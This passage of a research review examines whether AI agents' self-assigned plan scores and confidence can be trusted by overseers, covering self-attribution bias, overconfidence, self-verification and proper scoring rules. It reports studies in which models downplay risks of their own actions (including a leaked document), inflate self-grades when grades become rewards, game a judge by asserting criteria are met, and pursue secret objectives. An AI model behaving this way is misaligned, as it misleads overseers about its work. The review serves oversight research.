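The researchers also planted instructions to do something insecure in code comments, and kept only the patches in which models had followed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had itself leaked the document. Reversals this extreme were rare, but equally extreme ones in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

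The effect was usually strongest on-policy, when models rated what they had just produced. When the researchers put another model's patch in the same position in the conversation, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the prompt's layout alone can't explain the drop. A self-check that developers test on a fixed set of examples could therefore score 0.99 in the test and 0.89 in use. But in 200 computer-use scenarios with actions written in advance, models still rated some actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own.

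Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias. The study tested ten models, but only on short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in an agent that has worked for hours is unknown.

### Scores before and after the choice

Khullar and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles scoring and choosing among plans. Models rated every option in a multiple-choice question from 0 to 10, picked one, and then rated them all again. The second time, they rated their chosen option more favourably, both when judging correctness and when judging harm. Seeing the options twice could have explained an equal change in every rating, but the ratings did not change equally.

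This bias was weaker and less consistent than the one on code. In a related test, seven of the ten models gave harsher harm ratings, on average, to essays they hadn't written when the essays were presented as their own.

A higher score after the choice isn't always a sign of bias. If plans A and B tie at first and the model then picks A, it may have slightly preferred A all along, and the second scores may just reflect that preference. Even then, the second scores make the choice look better supported to an overseer than it was.

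In the server example, suppose the agent picks plan A for its speed, although B scores higher, 7.4 to 7.2, and then raises A's safety score from 6 to 7. A's total rises to 7.5, and an overseer who sees only the final table would conclude that the scores led to the choice. Software can guard against this by saving the scores before the agent names a plan, but the agent may have settled on A before writing any scores.

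### Whether it matters what the label says

In Khullar and colleagues' study, simply telling a model who wrote something made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings of the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different conclusion. To remove any trace of writing style, they had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 and score one another's selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, the models showed no overall self-preference after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. When the researchers told the judges that a selection was either their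 own or another language model's, selections labeled "own" scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled "other", whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale equals about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of ten. Khullar and colleagues would have considered an effect of that size small, because they were comparing it with the much larger shifts from placing an action in the model's own turn. Taste may also explain some of the difference, since a judge has more freedom in scoring a story idea than a security flaw.

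The label raised the proposals' novelty scores but lowered their feasibility scores by 0.12 points. It might likewise raise the scores in one column of a plan table and lower those in another.

In the medical study, naming the models slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on 200 of the questions. But the labels were product names, and a model may not know its own. The other judges could also see the names. If they ranked Claude Opus 5 higher because of its reputation, their rankings would move closer to the one it gave itself, and its measured bias would shrink even if it judged no more fairly. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 5 had the best average rank and was the only judge whose reduction stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

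When an agent has just written three plans, the conversation already shows that they are its own, so changing "score your plans" to "score these plans" would probably do little to reduce any bias toward them.

### Familiarity and self-recognition

Two explanations of self-preference are common. According to the familiarity account, models favour text that is predictable to them, and their own text is the most predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. According to the self-recognition account, models favour their own text because they recognise it as theirs.

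Pombal and colleagues tested both accounts on nine models whose internals are public. When they compared only outputs with low perplexity for the judge, the overestimation ratio on code was still 1.48, so familiarity didn't explain all of that bias. On medical answers and writing instructions, almost no self-preference remained (ratios of 1.03 and 0.94). They also asked each judge which outputs it had written. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognized as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On the other two tasks, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

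This favours self-recognition as the cause, but not decisively. A judge may label a program as its own because the program solves the problem the way the judge would, and mark it as correct for the same reason. Recognition would then correlate with the bias without causing it.

Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation. Each model's selections of story ingredients followed a distinctive pattern, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet models didn't favour their own selections when these were unlabelled. This is a weak test of familiarity because the models hadn't written any of the ingredients, so a selection was probably much less familiar to a model than its own prose would be.

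Neither account easily explains self-attribution bias. A patch is just as familiar in a fresh conversation as in the model's own turn, yet the ratings differ, and telling the model that it wrote the patch has little effect. On code, the bias seems to appear only when the model rates its own work in the conversation where it has just produced it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment, and that models trained to behave as coherent agents then judge in line with what they have done. They did not examine the models' internal activity, so this remains a hypothesis.

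### When every plan is the model's own

Most studies of self-preference compare a model's work with someone else's. In the server example, the agent wrote all three plans, so a bias that raised every score equally would not change their order. Adding 1 to every score raises the totals of A, B and C from 7.2, 7.4 and 7.0 to 8.2, 8.4 and 8.0, and B still comes first. But the shift can seriously affect the decision whether to run a plan. If the overseer approves any plan with a total of at least 8, none qualifies before the shift and all three qualify after it. The shift also matters if the table includes a plan from the user. A user's plan that deserves 7.9 should rank first, but if its score stays at 7.9 while the agent's scores rise, it would rank last.

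The results on code suggest that the shift would not be the same for every plan. If bad plans gain more than good ones, the totals move closer together, and ordinary variation between runs is more likely to put a bad plan first. The plan that came most naturally to the agent might also score higher, because it is more familiar, than two that the agent wrote only to fill out the list, although none of these studies tested this.

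The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy each plan into a new conversation, as part of a user's message, and ask for the scores there. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the plan again, but it works whatever causes the bias. The same model may still overlook the errors it made when it wrote the plan. A judge from another model family is less likely to share those errors, and a panel from several families should do better still.

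An overseer who has to use the agent's own scores can at least measure the bias by taking past plans with known outcomes and having the agent score each one twice, once in the original conversation and once in a fresh one. If the original scores are one point higher on average for good and bad plans alike, raising the approval threshold from 8 to 9 corrects for the bias. But if they are two points higher for bad plans and no higher for good ones, changing the threshold can't fully correct for it, because some bad plans will score as high as good ones.

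## Do the scores predict how a plan will turn out?

Comparing scores with the known outcomes of past plans can reveal both whether an agent is biased towards its own work and how well its scores predict outcomes. Most of the research tests stated probabilities rather than marks out of ten.

### Three measures of a forecast

Suppose the server agent has carried out ten plans. It gave five of them a 90% chance of success, and three of those worked. It gave the other five a 60% chance, and one worked.

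To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group similar forecasts, find the gap between the average stated chance and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. Here the gaps are 30 points (90% stated, 60% actual) and 40 points (60% stated, 20% actual), so the ECE is 0.35.

The Brier score counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and averages the squared errors:

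Brier = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.01 if the plan works and 0.81 if it fails. The average over the ten plans is 0.325. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC compares each of the four plans that worked with each of the six that failed. The plan that worked has the higher forecast in 12 of the 24 pairs, the same forecast in 10 and the lower one in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

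| Forecasts | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
| 40% for every plan | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% corrected to 60%, and 60% to 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

An agent that always states its average success rate, 40%, gets a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the first agent, although its AUROC is no better than guessing. In the last row, an overseer with enough past outcomes replaces each stated number with the success rate that usually goes with it. This fixes the calibration but leaves the plans in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

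### Agents forecasting their own software work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents could predict their own success. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A patch counted as successful if it passed the project's tests.

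Separate runs of the same model then estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the estimating run received the task and could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it received the record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, again without running the tests. Another version of the final review added an instruction to look for bugs before giving the estimate.

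| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Stated before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Stated after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Stated after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models succeeded far less often than they predicted. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a chance of success of at least 70%, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%. Models that judged another model's patches were overconfident about those too, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

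The estimates were little better at separating successes from failures than at matching the actual success rate. For estimates made after the work, the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so neither model clearly beat guessing. Estimates made before the work did slightly better for all three models, but each difference was small enough to be chance.

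If the difference is real, seeing a plausible patch may have raised the reviewer's score. In one task, a model put its chance of success at 45% beforehand because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. After seeing a tidy patch, it put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

These results look very different from the AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' study, where models also rated software patches in a fresh conversation. Harder tasks probably explain much of the gap, since a patch that touches four files can fail in ways a reader won't notice without running it.

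The models' estimates of success fell as they worked, but mostly did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate. Its estimates fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). An overseer who stopped every run once the estimate fell below 20% would have stopped many successful runs. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checks and stayed there.

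### Lower scores or better ones

The search for bugs brought every model's estimates closer to its actual success rate. With success rates this low, subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would also bring them closer, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the models learned anything about individual patches.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches. GPT's fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so the new prompt had only shifted its scores down. A correction curve fitted to GPT's ordinary estimates was far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But those ordinary estimates barely separated good patches from bad, so the curve must have moved nearly all the estimates towards 35%, making them much like those of the agent that always gives 40%.

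For the other two models, searching for bugs may have added information. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, though the gap between working and failing patches wasn't statistically significant for either model. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working because it matched the code around it. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would drop the new field, and the fix did fail. The search cost about twice as much per task, $0.52 against $0.23.

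Some models also rarely report low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) but did not raise its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

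Overconfidence can also shrink simply because a newer model solves more tasks, so an overseer who reads that a new model is better calibrated should check whether its AUROC also improved.

### Newer models

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of simulated household robots, includes the newest models in this research. It tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each model controlled a robot through 100 tasks, from simple gestures to sequences such as cleaning a stain and then sitting down. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the robot drop what it was holding.

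Before, during and after each task, each model listed the goals it predicted it would meet or judged it had met, and gave a probability that its list was exactly right. All eight models were generally overconfident. Even after finishing, they tended to report more than they had achieved, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of these final reports ranged from 9% to 35%. In one task, the robot had to eat bread but ate an eggplant, and the model reported progress with 96% confidence.

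The stated confidence was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 before the work and 0.69 to 0.86 after it. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kaddour and colleagues', because they measure how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones, and correctly reporting a failure counts as a right judgment. The two measures are most similar before the work, when the models mostly forecast near-complete success, so a wrong forecast usually meant a failed task. But the tasks varied so much in difficulty that a model could have scored well just by stating lower confidence on the long ones.

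Gemini 3.8 Flash is a real example of calibration without discrimination. Its confidence scores for whether its latest action had advanced the task had an AUROC of only 0.53. Yang and colleagues then fitted a correction curve that lowered the scores' ECE to 0.03%, but all the corrected scores fell into a single group close to the model's average accuracy.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) found that some models do better on single questions. It tested 15 model entries from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 generations on 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

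Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing every answer with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the fifteen entries did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest models.

Two forecasters can have equal Brier scores but differ in how well they know when they are right, because the score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. The volunteer's stated confidence had about half the squared error of that constant forecast, while Gemini's had about 28% less than its own. A plan's outcome is harder to forecast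 than an answer's correctness, because it depends on many actions that the agent has yet to take.

### Confidence that shows in choices

Researchers can infer a model's confidence from what it does, without using stated numbers. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) had 17 models play the Delegate Game. Each model first saw how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. Then, for each of a different set of questions, it either answered or passed the question to the teammate, trying to get as many right answers as possible for the team. Ackerman had already tested each model alone on these questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had gotten wrong.

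When visible signs of difficulty were controlled for, the models' decisions still correlated with how likely the models were to be right, but weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.5 at best. More recent models did better, and the results varied between sets of questions. The models also relied heavily on the visible signs, which would help an outsider just as much.

An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, separates a model's sense of what it knows from its willingness to act on that sense. Grok 3 delegated too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely. A model can therefore have a useful internal signal and still use it badly, just as it can rank its plans well while scoring them all too high. The models in both studies are now old.

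Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested a task closer to planning. In their main test, each of 20 models received 30 problems and half of the tokens it would normally need to attempt them all. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. The researchers scored the plans on a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is the best possible plan:

efficiency = (model's result − random result) / (best possible result − random result)

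No model did best in all four subjects (mathematics, science, coding and a mixed set of expert questions). Reasoning usually helped models solve more problems, but it didn't consistently help them pick the right ones. When the researchers enforced the token limits that the models had set themselves, most plans did worse than random selection because the limits cut off unfinished answers. A model that can't keep within a limit it has just set will probably also give poor estimates in the cost column of a plan table.

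Some models also planned to attempt unsolvable problems. When the researchers replaced every problem with an unsolvable one, the right plan was to attempt none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash left about three-quarters of the problems out of its plan, while two open models trained to reason, Qwen3 32B and GPT-oss-20B, left out less than 8%.

### Ranking plans for the same task

Most of these tests compare forecasts for different tasks, but the server agent has to compare three plans for the same task. A forecaster can do well on these tests and still be useless for comparing the plans. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a forecaster whose scores depended on how hard each question was and not on the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. Such a forecaster would give plans A, B and C the same score because they are all for the same task.

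In one test, models' stated confidence depended little on which answer they were scoring. Researchers sampled ten answers to each question from 11 models of roughly the GPT-4o generation and compared the confidence that each model stated for different answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in confidence between answers with different meanings was larger than the gap between answers with the same meaning by only 0.03 on one set of questions and 0.07 on another. The questions had short factual answers, which aren't plans, and newer models may be more sensitive to differences between answers. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that an agent can tell a good plan from a bad one because it can tell hard tasks from easy ones.

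An agent that picks the plan with the highest score also tends to overestimate that plan's chance of success, even if no score is biased. Suppose plans A, B and C each have a 60% chance of success, and the agent's estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the three estimates will average about 68%, so the chosen plan will look about eight points better than it is because the agent chose it for its high estimate.

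An overseer can't easily tell from logs how well the agent ranks its plans, because logs record outcomes only for the plans it carried out. Running the rejected plans on a copy of the server would provide the missing outcomes, but the test would need many cases. With 100 tasks, the confidence intervals in Kaddour and colleagues' study extended about 0.12 on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.05 would take roughly 600 tasks.

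### Can a model check its own plan?

An overseer could also have the agent check each plan and reject the ones that won't work. Researchers disagree about how effective this is. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, had GPT-4 solve puzzles, criticise its own solutions and try again for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with using a program that checked each solution correctly and reported the first error.

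| Puzzle | First attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% |

GPT-4's checks did harm mostly by rejecting correct solutions. In a separate test of its verdicts on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. Only 5 of the 30 solutions it approved were correct, so its approval slightly lowered the chance that a solution was correct, from 24% to 17%, although 30 is a small sample. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 approved 131 of 155 correct plans and 64 of 345 incorrect ones, so its approval raised the chance that a plan was correct from 31% to 67%.

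Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reached a much more favourable conclusion in December 2025. They reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on small Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with five checks of each plan and a majority vote. A perfect checker would have raised it only slightly more, to 91.5%. On the disguised version, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8%.

The studies differ in several ways. Stechly and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and described the problems in English. Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, described the problems in a formal planning language, and included 16 solved examples in the planning prompt. Model ability seems to matter, since checking also helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Blocksworld but not the smaller Gemma 2 27B.

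Accuracy also depended heavily on how the model was told to check its plans. Bohnet and colleagues tested different instructions on larger Blocksworld problems, of which Gemini 1.5 Pro initially solved about 56%. Asking it generally to evaluate the plan raised this to only 57.5%, while telling it to verify every action raised it to 64.0%. Giving it a procedure for each action (look up its preconditions, check that they hold, write down the resulting state) raised accuracy to 74.4%, and adding the formal rules of the puzzle raised it to 79.5%.

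The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do, because Stechly and colleagues also found a gain on Blocksworld and most of Gemini's gain depended on detailed instructions. Neither paper covers the models of 2026, which may need less guidance. The remaining errors in Bohnet and colleagues' study were mostly bad plans that the model approved, which is worse than rejecting good plans if approval lets an agent go ahead.

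Asking a model to score a plan for safety is similar to the general request that barely helped. Before the server agent scores plan B, an overseer could have it list what each step needs, such as enough disk space or a recent backup, and check each item. This should catch some bad plans, but not those that fail for a reason nobody listed.

### What happens inside the model

At least in small models, internal activity predicts success better than the stated numbers do. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer 1,000 trivia questions and state its confidence, which was close to the maximum for nearly 98% of them. The stated confidence predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.554, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity reached 0.805.

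In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined this gap in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers can look for a direction in that space along which some property increases. One direction tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another tracked the confidence it stated when asked only for its confidence.

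The two directions were nearly unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04. The confidence direction also affected the confidence that the models stated. When Miao and Ungar pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activity along it, the model's average stated confidence on mathematics questions rose from 45% to 86%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 18%.

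The similarity was lower when a model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. With a different method of finding the directions, it reached +0.26 when a model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it did both. An agent that writes a plan and scores it in one reply is doing much the same thing. This is another reason, besides the self-attribution bias described earlier, to ask for scores in a separate conversation.

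The evidence doesn't quite show that a model has an accurate estimate of its chances but fails to report it. The classifier was trained on the correct answers, so it may have found a pattern that the model never uses. The similarity also depends on the method, as the difference between 0.04 and 0.26 suggests. Even perpendicular directions can carry related information if activity along one tends to rise with activity along the other. The results come from small models and may not hold for frontier agents.

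Still, training can make the stated number reflect the missing information. Cacioli trained Gemma to state confidence that matched how often it had answered each question correctly. The planned version failed because nearly all of its examples had high confidence. A later version that included questions the model usually got wrong raised the AUROC to 0.774, but the model then stated almost only 5% or 95%, and its answers became less accurate.

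According to Cacioli, a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues found that models compute their confidence automatically while they write an answer, store it at positions next to the answer, and retrieve it when they state a number. The stored information explained differences in stated confidence that word probabilities did not. If plan scores work the same way, a score could come from an assessment the model made while writing the plan, rather than being invented when the overseer asks for it, but it could still be wrong.

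### An accurate forecast and the reason for a choice

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't show why an agent chose its plan, because a score can be accurate without reflecting the reasons for the choice. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the model runs that estimated success did not choose between plans, so their estimates could have been accurate without affecting any decision.

In the Delegate Game, by contrast, the models stated no confidence, but they tended to keep the questions they could answer and delegate the others. So something related to their chance of success probably influenced the choice. Ackerman could not fully rule out other cues, such as signs of difficulty he hadn't measured.

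Comparing a model's forecasts with outcomes shows whether the forecasts are accurate. An overseer who wants to know whether they affect the model's choice of plan needs to run the experiments described earlier, changing only the facts about likely success between versions of a plan.

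## What happens to the scores when something depends on them?

In most of the studies, a model lost nothing by giving its own work a low score. But in the server example, a low safety score can drop plan B from first place or stop the agent from acting. If developers also train the agent on how its tasks turn out, the training will push the scores toward whatever earns the reward.

### When the score is the reward

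In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program or another model assigns each one a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the server agent gives plan B a 6 for safety on half its runs and a 9 on the other half, and the reward is the score divided by ten. The average reward is 0.75. A 9 gets a reward of 0.9, so training makes 9s more common. This can happen without any intention to mislead on the agent's part, and plan B is no safer than before.

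In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) turn this argument into a proof. Wireheading means raising a reward by tampering with the measurement instead of doing the task. The proof assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, that honest grades average less than 1 because the model's work is imperfect, and that the model can always give itself a 1. If its work deserves 0.6, an honest grade gives it 0.4 less than the maximum. It can't make up the difference later, because it could have given itself a 1 in every later round anyway. When the model gives every plan a 1, a careless plan gets the same reward as a careful one.

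The proof identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may not find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

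Inflation here is the average self-grade minus the average measured quality. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade was ignored. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade was ignored, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Llama mostly abandoned the task when its grade was the reward, but Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades.

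The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so the reward explains only the difference of 0.37 between them, not the whole 0.92. Some of that difference probably came from worse summaries. Llama's summaries scored about 0.05 when its grade was the reward, compared with about 0.20 when the outside measure was. If they also scored about 0.20 when the grade was ignored, then making the grade the reward raised Llama's average grade from roughly 0.75 to 0.97, and the fall in quality accounts for the rest of the difference. The outside measure was also harsh, because it counted the words a summary shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary shares only some of them. A grade of 0.75 may therefore have been less inflated than it looks.

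Both models are small and the tasks are short. Africa and Ting note that a frontier model might not inflate its grades, or might do so more subtly. But a safety score for a server move is more like the summaries than the sums, because no simple check can show that it's wrong.

A self-assessment can also earn a reward indirectly, by influencing a judge model's grade. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes training in which a judge model graded each answer against a list of criteria. As training went on, one model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge sometimes gave these answers high marks, and the researchers had to regrade them with instructions not to reward the claim alone. This is another reason to hide the agent's scores from a second model that checks its plans.

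### Rewarding accurate scores

A different reward can make honesty the best policy. Suppose plan B has a probability p of working and the agent reports q. The agent's expected Brier penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's report affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rules lack it, including the absolute error, which penalizes the plain distance between the report and the outcome. For a plan with a 60% chance of working, the expected penalties are:

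| Reported chance | Brier penalty | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under absolute error, an agent that knows the chance is 60% does best by reporting 100%.

Rewarding calibration alone can favor deliberate errors. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence has a Brier penalty of zero, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected penalty of 0.24. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. With honest confidence, the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². The honest attempt earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate error still earns nothing, so the model gains by both answering well and reporting honestly. Not every proper scoring rule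 can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic rule's penalties have no upper limit, and under it the honest attempt would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the deliberate error's zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its AUROC was also higher (0.69 against 0.50), and its accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, against 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness, so its stated probabilities still missed the actual success rate by about 21 percentage points on average. An agent trained on one kind of plan could be similarly unreliable on another.

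The reward also can't train a model to state a number that it never produces during training. The usual training method samples several replies to the same question and favours those that earn more than the group's average. If every reply states 95%, there is no lower number to favour. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to check which confidence values a model already produces before training it for calibration.

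A mathematical proof has no later outcome to check a score against, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used another model's grade instead. Their proof-writing model had tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained it to write a proof, list the problems in it and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's grade for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof earned 0.24 by grading it 0 and nothing by grading it 1. Writing a correct proof and recognizing it as correct earned 1, so the model always had more to gain from a correct proof than from admitting failure.

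The self-assessment part of the reward also depended on whether the listed problems were real. Shao and colleagues added this check because a verifier trained only on scores could correctly give a flawed proof a low score while inventing the flaws. The check raised the quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. An overseer who tested only the scores' accuracy would have missed the improvement.

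Shao and colleagues then tested a task much like an agent choosing among its own plans. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and the researchers selected the proof it had graded highest. These proofs scored significantly better than the average attempt. However, the model had been trained to match the grades of the same verifier that scored the proofs, so the test could not reveal errors that both overlooked. Training also penalized the absolute difference between the model's grade and the verifier's. Leaving aside the check on the listed problems, a model that gives its proof a 60% chance of full marks and a 40% chance of none earns the most reward by claiming full marks. Its grade is therefore a best guess at the verifier's verdict and carries little information about how sure the model is.

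### Scores with no outcome to check

A Brier score compares a forecast with what happened, so it can be used to grade "Plan B has a 60% chance of working" once plan B works or fails. Somebody would first have to turn "Safety: 9" into a forecast, such as the chance that the move exposes customer records within a week. Even then, an agent could understate rare dangers for a long time with little penalty. If the true chance is 3% and the agent reports 0%, its expected penalty rises by only 0.0009.

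A statement about why the agent chose B is harder still, because no later event shows whether it was right. Researchers can create a suitable outcome by changing one factor and observing whether the decision changes. (The training on decision weights described earlier avoided the problem by giving the models known preferences.)

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) built a reward from this idea. They inserted a word or a hint into a question, such as a remark that a teacher favoured answer A, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer to the altered question. It earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the examples, so always mentioning it would have earned no more than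 never mentioning it.

The correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the model's explanation was close to zero before training. After training, it reached 0.66 for hints in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.54 for random words. Training on one kind of insertion carried over only weakly to the other. Models trained instead to predict whether an insertion had mattered learned to detect its influence but still left it out of their explanations, so an agent may need separate training to report an influence it can already identify.

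The reward had a flaw that would also affect score tables. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered to the original model and didn't update the labels as training changed the model. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels. Blandfort and Pawar found a related side effect when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

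*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) applies the method to a wider range of self-reports, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the answer. Before any training on these reports, even strong models made simple mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one problem would call at least one of a list of common built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. Reinforcement learning improved the overall accuracy of the reports in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to question types left out of training. Zeng and colleagues don't interpret this as clear evidence of introspection.

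### Training models to admit what they did

An overseer may care less about the exact score than about whether the agent will disclose something that counts against its plan. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model gave a false answer to a factual question and then admitted it when asked. They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep that objective secret.

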